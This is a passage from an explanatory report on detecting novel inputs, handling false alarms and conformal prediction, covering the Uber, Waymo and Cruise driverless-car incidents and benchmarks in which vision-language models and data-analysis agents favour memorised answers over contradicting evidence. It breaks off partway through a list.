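Benchmarks show a similar division. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detection scores on networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The results below are for its most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, using the score that worked best on each set.

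| Unfamiliar images | Share missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked set | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also hand-checked | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

A real user would do somewhat worse, since nobody can choose the best score for a kind of novelty that has not appeared yet.

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 photographs that were in ImageNet by mistake. People had labelled each as one of the 1,000 classes, but three rounds of checking confirmed that none of the photographs belongs to any of them. For example, a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled as an electric ray. Human labellers had got these images wrong, so the miss rate applies to unusually hard cases, not to unfamiliar objects in general.

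The networks' features often contained enough information to recognise these images. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which measure how well a picture matches a written label. They gave the models the names of the known classes and a second list of things outside those classes. When a language model wrote the second list by naming close relatives of each known class, the best system missed 51.3% of the unfamiliar objects. It missed only 6.0% when the list contained their correct names. Most of the difficulty was therefore in knowing which alternatives to list.

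Subtle novelty was also much harder to detect in other tests. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which chooses the second list differently, missed 60.9% of the NINCO images but only 18.2% of a set of textures.

Mistakes in a benchmark can make a detector look far worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training data already included office memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Across 19 corrected tests, a simple classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar data distinguished it from familiar data with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, while detectors without such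 examples did worse.

### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks usually contain many unfamiliar inputs, but in use they may be very rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is truly strange, and a detector catches 95% of strange inputs with false alarms on 5% of the others. Among a million inputs:

- 100 are strange, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and 49,995 of them cause false alarms.

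The probability that an alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

or about 1 in 527. The alarm still carries information, since it makes strangeness 19 times as probable as before, but the starting probability was very low. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. If the detector caught only 35% of the strange inputs, as the best one did on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about 0.07% of its alarms would be real.

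The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares inputs in pairs, one strange and one ordinary, no matter how rare the strange ones are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, are more informative when strange inputs are rare.

### When it pays to stop

A low share of real alarms does not make a detector useless, because a missed case may cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability of trouble after an alarm, H the harm if the system carries on and trouble follows, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the harm completely, carrying on has an expected cost of pH and stopping costs C. Stopping therefore pays when

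pH > C, or H/C > 1/p

In the example, if every strange input leads to trouble, acting on the alarm is worthwhile only when H is more than about 530 times C. For a photo app that asks its user to confirm a label, the benefit of catching a wrong label is perhaps ten times the inconvenience of the question, so the app should ignore the alarm. A machine that could injure someone should stop if stopping takes only a few seconds.

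When there is no alarm, the probability that the input is strange is 5 in 949,910, or about 1 in 190,000. If the harm (H) is more than about 190,000 times the loss from stopping (C), the system should not act on any input. So this detector changes the decision only when H/C is between about 530 and 190,000.

The figures also depend on what happens after a strange input. If only one strange input in five leads to trouble, the lower limit rises to about 2,600. If stopping prevents only half of the harm, the limit doubles. Stopping can also cause more disruption when many systems stop at once, as when driverless taxis blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco.

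A quick second check can make it much easier to decide whether to stop. If another detector has the same error rates and makes errors independently of the first, about 90 strange inputs and 2,500 ordinary ones will set off both alarms. About 3.5% of these double alarms are real, so stopping is justified if letting a strange input through would do at least about 29 times as much harm as stopping. The benefit would be smaller if the two detectors shared a camera or a network.

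### Declining to answer

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the simplest response to an alarm. It makes the remaining answers more reliable, but the system answers fewer questions. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant cannot handle. When the share of such requests rose to 30%, the precision of a rule chosen under the old conditions fell to 0.753. Adjusting the rule to the exact new share brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

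That correction works when the mix of requests changes but each kind of request still has the same right answer. In a harder test, the requests looked the same as before, but some of the right answers changed. With a 5% change, recalibrating with newly labelled examples restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests the system accepted. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

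### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. The standard version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1.
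4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.6, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 40%. If the model assigns a photograph 97% for "cat", the set is {cat}. If it assigns 55% for "cat" and 45% for "dog", the set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee requires the new example and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The score of the new example's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will then be large.

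An unfamiliar input breaks this assumption. If the cat and dog classifier gives a photograph of a bus a 97% probability of "cat", the method returns {cat}. A single label looks like the method's most certain answer, but any set drawn from "cat" and "dog" would be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If one input in 1,000 is of a rare kind and the set is always wrong for those inputs, overall coverage falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

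Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold for four language models while each answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed the models messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% because the messages changed the probabilities the models gave the correct answers.

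*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a way to correct a model when the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. The method gives more weight to old examples of the kinds of input that have become more common. It requires a good estimate of how much more common each kind has become, and it can't work for a kind that was absent from the old examples. When this method can't be used, somebody has to collect new labelled examples or accept that the guarantee no longer holds.

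### Looking again, asking a person and falling back

Further observations can show whether an alarm came from a single odd input or the start of a change in the data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared detectors that evaluate each satellite image separately with detectors that evaluate a window of images together. The single-image detectors responded immediately but were only modestly accurate, while the window-based detectors could detect changes well, but only after enough images had arrived.

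*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measured this delay for programs that screen text for harmful content. In 694 of 800 tests (86.8%), the detector raised an alarm after the inputs changed and raised none on a matching stream that did not change. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10% depending on the program. The slowest combination took an average of about 94 steps to detect text that switched between languages. That delay may be acceptable for a content filter but is far too slow for a car about to hit something. This kind of detector also looks for a lasting change in the stream, so it may never react to a single strange input.

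Asking a person works best when the system can choose which cases to send. Hu and Su describe a rule that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026 for groups of language models that debate a question. The system acts on its own if the conformal set contains exactly one answer, and otherwise refers the question to a person. Wang and colleagues reported that the rule intercepted 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer. It has the same weakness as the system in the bus example, because a confident mistake produces a set with one answer. In 12% of the cases where Hu and Su's added messages changed their four models' combined answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer without asking anyone.

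The number of alarms also limits this approach. At one minute each, a person would need about 835 hours to check the 50,090 alarms in the earlier example and would find 95 strange inputs. To do better than the model on the hardest cases, the reviewer would also need information the model lacked or the patience to study them at length.

A fallback replaces the model's decision with a more cautious action, such as slowing down or switching to a simpler program. It should not depend on whatever failed. For example, a weather service could switch from a learned model to a physics-based one when conditions approach a record, because physics-based models forecast records more accurately. The benefit would depend on how reliably a detector recognised the approaching record. A robot arm in a factory can safely stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it in the air.

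## Automated vehicles: trackers, filters and unusual road scenes

A driverless car has to deal with odd readings while it is moving. At 45 miles per hour, it travels about 20 metres for every second it waits for better evidence. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) take readings many times a second, and some of those readings are wrong, so engineers rarely let a car act on a single one. A program called a tracker combines the readings into an estimate of where each object is and how it is moving.

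### How a tracker weighs a new reading

The best-known tracker is the Kalman filter. It predicts where an object will be at the next reading, compares the reading with that prediction, and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. For a single coordinate, the update is

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise.

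Suppose the tracker predicts that an object is at 0, with P = 1 and R = 1. K is then one half, so a false reading of 10 moves the estimate to 5, as in the earlier example with a normal prior and normal errors. If the variance grows by 1 between readings and the next two readings are correctly 0, the estimate falls to 2 and then to about 0.8. The error fades within a few readings, but by then the car may have swerved or braked because of the false reading.

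A gate prevents this by discarding any reading too far from the prediction. The difference between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of √(P + R), which is about 1.41 here. A gate of three standard deviations therefore accepts readings within 4.24 of the prediction. The tracker discards the reading of 10, and its estimate stays at 0.

Now suppose the object really is at 10 and the tracker's estimate is wrong, perhaps because it confused the object with something else a moment ago. The new readings are all about 10, which is correct. Each time the tracker discards one, P grows by 1 and the gate widens a little.

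| Reading | Predicted variance P | Gate, 3√(P + 1) | What happens to a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 4.24 | Rejected |
| 5th | 5 | 7.35 | Rejected |
| 10th | 10 | 9.95 | Rejected |
| 11th | 11 | 10.39 | Accepted |

The tracker rejects ten true readings before it accepts the eleventh, which moves the estimate to 9.17. Without a gate, the estimate would have gone to 5, then 8, then 9.2. At ten readings a second, the gate delays the correction by one second.

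The delay depends heavily on how fast the engineers let the uncertainty grow. Slow growth suits objects that move predictably, but it delays the tracker's response when one moves unexpectedly. If P rose by only 0.1 for each missed update, the tracker would reject 92 true readings, which would take more than nine seconds.

Some trackers reduce the weight of distant readings instead of rejecting them, which limits their influence as a robust loss does. Another common method is to start a second, provisional track from the rejected readings and confirm it if several of them agree. If three consecutive readings had to agree, the tracker would find the object at 10 after three readings instead of eleven. But a new track has no history, so its first few readings give the object's position but little information about its motion.

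### The Uber crash in Tempe

A lack of motion history contributed to the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

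Uber's software gave each object a class and predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
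|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
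| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the information that she was moving towards the car's lane, which was true whatever she was classified as. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. This was a case of ignoring, because a series of correct observations had almost no effect on what the car did.

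Keeping the history might not have been enough to correct the prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some earlier positions, and it still predicted that the object would travel along the next lane. Its assumption about how vehicles and bicycles behave in a lane seems to have outweighed the little motion it had recorded, though the NTSB does not separate the two effects.

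The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how abruptly it could begin. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it could have stopped normally if the software had predicted her path.

The car recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber's design then held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. The danger remained when it ended, but the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator,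 who had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The tracker's faults are established, but the NTSB did not call them the probable cause.

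Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which could also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands.

### Braking for something harmless

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because its software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist. Without the delay, the car would have braked or swerved violently.

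Such braking is itself dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car needs 30 metres more to stop, so it hits the first if it was following 20 metres behind. This is derailment, because a harmless observation has far too much effect. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

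Uber's fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB's count does not include what the test cars were doing at the time, so it does not show whether needless braking caused these collisions.

After the crash in Tempe, Uber removed the delay, allowed the car to brake four times as abruptly, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the newer software included other changes, so the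 result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. If so, better tracking had reduced both kinds of error. The evidence is thin, though, because by then the cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, and low speed makes the problem easier. In the time the gate took to reject ten true readings, a car would travel 20 metres at 45 miles per hour but only 11 at 25.

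### A pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the centre turn lane, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless Waymo taxi came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

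Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with NHTSA, states that the software may have wrongly predicted the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The company left the field for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted that the pickup would move along its length, as nearly all vehicles do. If a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second with its body turned 15 degrees from its direction of travel, a prediction along its length will be about 2.6 metres too far to one side after one second, which is most of a lane's width.

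If this is right, the software repeatedly ignored data that contradicted its prediction, and the case is unusual for how long the contradiction lasted. A single odd angle might be a sensor error, but the pickup stayed at the same angle the whole time, and every new position contradicted the prediction in the same way. The second collision also shows why a second car with the same software provides no independent check. It is likely to make the same guess about the pickup, whereas two human drivers might have guessed differently. Waymo had installed a correction in all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

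### The Cruise car that pulled over

Two months earlier, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had responded to a rare event in a way that made it worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of traffic, its usual response, and dragged her about 6 metres.

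Cruise itself gave this explanation in its November 2023 recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles. Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's responded strongly to the unusual event, but it misidentified it. This was derailment, because the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

Cruise's engineers meant pulling over to be a cautious response, and it normally is, but this depends on the system having correctly identified what the car hit and where that person is now. If it has not, a fallback that involves moving relies on the same faulty interpretation that made a fallback necessary.

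### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo cars can also send specific requests to the company's remote assistants, who answer them but do not drive the cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). This limits what the assistants can do in an emergency. In the incident Axios describes, a local police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way.

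On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said it had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car would sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that this was the safest choice. With so many lights dark at once, the requests came faster than the assistants could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

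An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue grows. Ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening with 5 requests a minute, they would be idle most of the time. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour for an assistant.

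A staffing plan based on ordinary days assumes that cars run into trouble independently of one another. That assumption fails in a power cut, when every car faces the same unusual conditions. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard to do if the system treats each request separately.

The cars recognised that the dark lights were unusual and responded cautiously. This would have been harmless for one car, but it blocked streets when many did it together. Cars that could handle most dark junctions without asking for help would have reduced the problem more than additional assistants, but they would also have made more unsupervised decisions at junctions where they were unsure.

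### Flooded roads

Waymo's next recalls involved scenes that a single car rarely meets but a large fleet meets routinely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at a lower speed.

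A detector for unfamiliar scenes would not have helped here, because the car had already detected the water. It slowed down when it should have changed its plan. Slowing down is a sensible compromise when a driver is unsure about a wet patch, but it does not make deep water safe to enter.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's first remedy kept the cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was likely, and the company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Such a restriction can work well for flooding caused by forecast weather, but it doesn't help when a water main bursts.

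### Closed freeway lanes

Problems with roadworks have proved harder to fix. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed ramp in San Francisco. At the time, the company's cars in the Bay Area used freeways only with a human driver. A Waymo spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that one car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and that other vehicles, some with human drivers, had followed it in (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024).

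Two years later, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on freeways without a driver. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of them in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. After these 13 incidents, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The first is ignoring, while the second looks more like derailment, because the car reacted so strongly to one thing that it drove into something worse. Waymo does not state which reason applied to which car in May, and the two need different corrections. Making a car more sensitive to cones helps with the first, but the second requires a better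 way of comparing dangers.

The remedy addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which describes Waymo's later filings, says the company recorded eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where the cars could drive, and three more cases followed on 9 November.

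California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

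The reason the June correction fell short is not yet public. It may have handled the 13 known scenes better than closed lanes in general. Workers can close a lane with cones, signs, parked trucks or a line of patrol cars, and a correction that handles one arrangement may not handle another.

### A stop that did not last

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars correctly stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, but then drove past while the lights were still on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next, and with the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

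Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo says its cars pass thousands of them safely each week. The outlier was the mistaken prediction, which a reasonable rule turned into a dangerous action. A change presumably meant to improve the software caused this derailment.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after it had finished installing the correction on 17 November. The Austin school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December and 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the correction was in place. Waymo replied that it had received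 no citations since March 2026. These statements can both be true if later updates succeeded where the first one failed. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the explanation in the 2025 filing may not apply to them.

In a similar crash in May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once those vehicles had cleared the junction, the car drove forward without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not reliably kept following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight, Tiền Phong reports. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November.

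When an object is hidden, a tracker carries its last estimate forward and lets the uncertainty grow, rather than treating the object as gone. An instruction to stop needs the same treatment, and so did the movement of the woman in Tempe. In both crashes, the software had received the decisive information but stopped using it while it was still true.

### Incidents and crash rates

Even so, Waymo's cars are not more dangerous than human drivers on average. The company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer, though the percentages are Waymo's own. The Los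 Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles has been falling.

The cars can also react well to a sudden event. In January 2026, a child ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked vehicle, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo says that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this question, because it puts the human driver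 in the same situation as the car.

Crash rates do not measure most of the failures in the recalls. When a car commits such a failure without hitting anyone, such as passing a school bus or driving through a construction zone, it adds miles but no crash, which slightly improves the rate. Nearly all of the miles are ordinary driving, so a low crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes. Nobody has published how often the cars encountered a closed lane and handled it correctly.

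A large fleet regularly meets scenes that a single driver would probably never see. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so they would have met a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles about every five weeks. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to meet it.

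## Pictures and datasets that contradict what the model remembers

The Waymo car in San Antonio drove on after detecting the flood. Language models can also have the right information and make little use of it. If their training strongly suggests one answer, they may give it even when a picture or data file in their context plainly shows another. Here too, a prior conflicts with an observation, but there is no simple way to give heavier tails to a prior stored in a network's weights.

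### How a model can answer without counting

The vision-language models discussed here are language models that accept pictures as well as text. A component called the image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which become part of the model's context along with the question. When asked how many legs a dog in a picture has, the model could count them, or recognise a dog and give the usual number. Both methods give four on an ordinary photograph, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

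Training on ordinary photographs does little to teach a model to count. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model adds up a score for "four legs" and a score for "five legs". What it has learned about dogs puts "four" ahead by 6, which already gives "four" a probability of 99.75%. An ordinary photograph of a four-legged dog then produces a gradient of at most 0.0025 on each score, so the model learns little about counting from it.

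Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs, and this evidence on its own would put "five" ahead by 3. "Four" still leads by 3 overall, so "five" gets a probability of only about 5%. If the model had not recognised a dog, the same evidence would have given "five" about 95%.

The model gives the picture too little weight. A score of 3 means the picture is only about 20 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four, and a clear photograph should count for far more than that. The strong expectation of four legs is reasonable, since real five-legged dogs are much rarer than these numbers imply.

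### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on altered pictures. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. One picture showed an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures.

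On the altered pictures, average accuracy was 17.05% across all the tasks and 2.12% for animal legs alone. About 76% of the answers matched the familiar one, such as four legs for a dog. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs. Accuracy on these was 100% for the original pictures and 25.11% for the altered ones. The models were not just guessing, since random guesses would have been right about 50% of the time.

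Much of the effect came from what surrounded the altered part. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. This suggests that recognising the whole scene prompts the usual answer. But "background" covered both the scenery around a photographed animal and part of the familiar design of a flag or game board. Some of the gain may also have come from having less clutter to count through.

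A model can also form a misleading expectation from the picture itself. The researchers invented grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. Because the grids were new, the models could not have learned them from the internet. Accuracy on the cell that broke the pattern was 22.44%, and more than half of the wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

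Image encoders seem to preserve the information about the extra leg. A simple classifier that used only the encoders' output identified the number of legs correctly 95.26% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect the encoders of commercial models, so this result presumably comes from open ones.

Some of the tasks were difficult even for people. Car logos were often tiny, and counting the rows of a Go board is tedious. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The 17.05% figure therefore reflects both errors from memory and ordinary miscounting.

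### Easier pictures and small remedies

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes by keeping most of the counts small. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, choosing from four possible answers, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the familiar number.

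People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures. This slightly overstates how well a typical person would do, because the researchers screened the participants and took the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. Even so, the task was clearly easy for people.

Recent models made the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The best score on altered pictures was 64.6%, from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse than the best open models. The researchers had switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

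Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific words in the questions with more general ones, such as "animal" for "parrot", to find out what triggers the familiar answer. This made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context when computing an answer. In the two models they examined, the altered parts received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

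They then tried four ways to make models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Average gain on altered pictures, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 |
| Warn the model that some pictures are altered | 4.3 |
| Switch on reasoning (four models) | 3.8 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts (14 open models) | 3.3 |

These gains are small compared with a drop of 42 points. The attention method helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical remedy, because someone must mark the altered part beforehand and the reported results use the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring may have helped less than removing the background did in the earlier study because the counted parts often reveal the subject, just as a leg and a few feathers are enough to suggest a bird.

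The models wrongly gave the familiar number about 65% of the time when the researchers had removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, but only 22% to 36% of the time when they had added something.

### Gene data with the evidence removed or reversed

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether models depend less on memory when they can run calculations on the evidence, using agents that write and run programs to analyse biological data. The main test had 18 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in many individual cells. The agents used three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and two versions of GPT-5.6, and had no web access.

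For each question, the researchers prepared three edited versions of the data:

- **Evidence kept:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors, which should not affect the answer.
- **Evidence removed:** they deleted what was needed to settle the question, such as a gene or a group of patients.
- **Evidence reversed:** they changed the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

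They chose in advance a statistic that would settle each question, and recomputed it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also saved all the files in the same format, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in the file's header.

One question was which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so the data supported PAX7. All 16 runs of the various agents were right on the original data. Five switched to PAX7 after the swap, and only three of those five had also reported that the data were insufficient when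 PECAM1 was missing.

Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data at all. Shuffling the files changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. When the evidence was missing, the agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in most of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence supported the opposite answer, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

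Zhang and Li combine these results in a measure they call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a question only if it meets three conditions:

1. It answers correctly on the original data.
2. When the evidence is removed, it changes its answer or reports that the data cannot decide.
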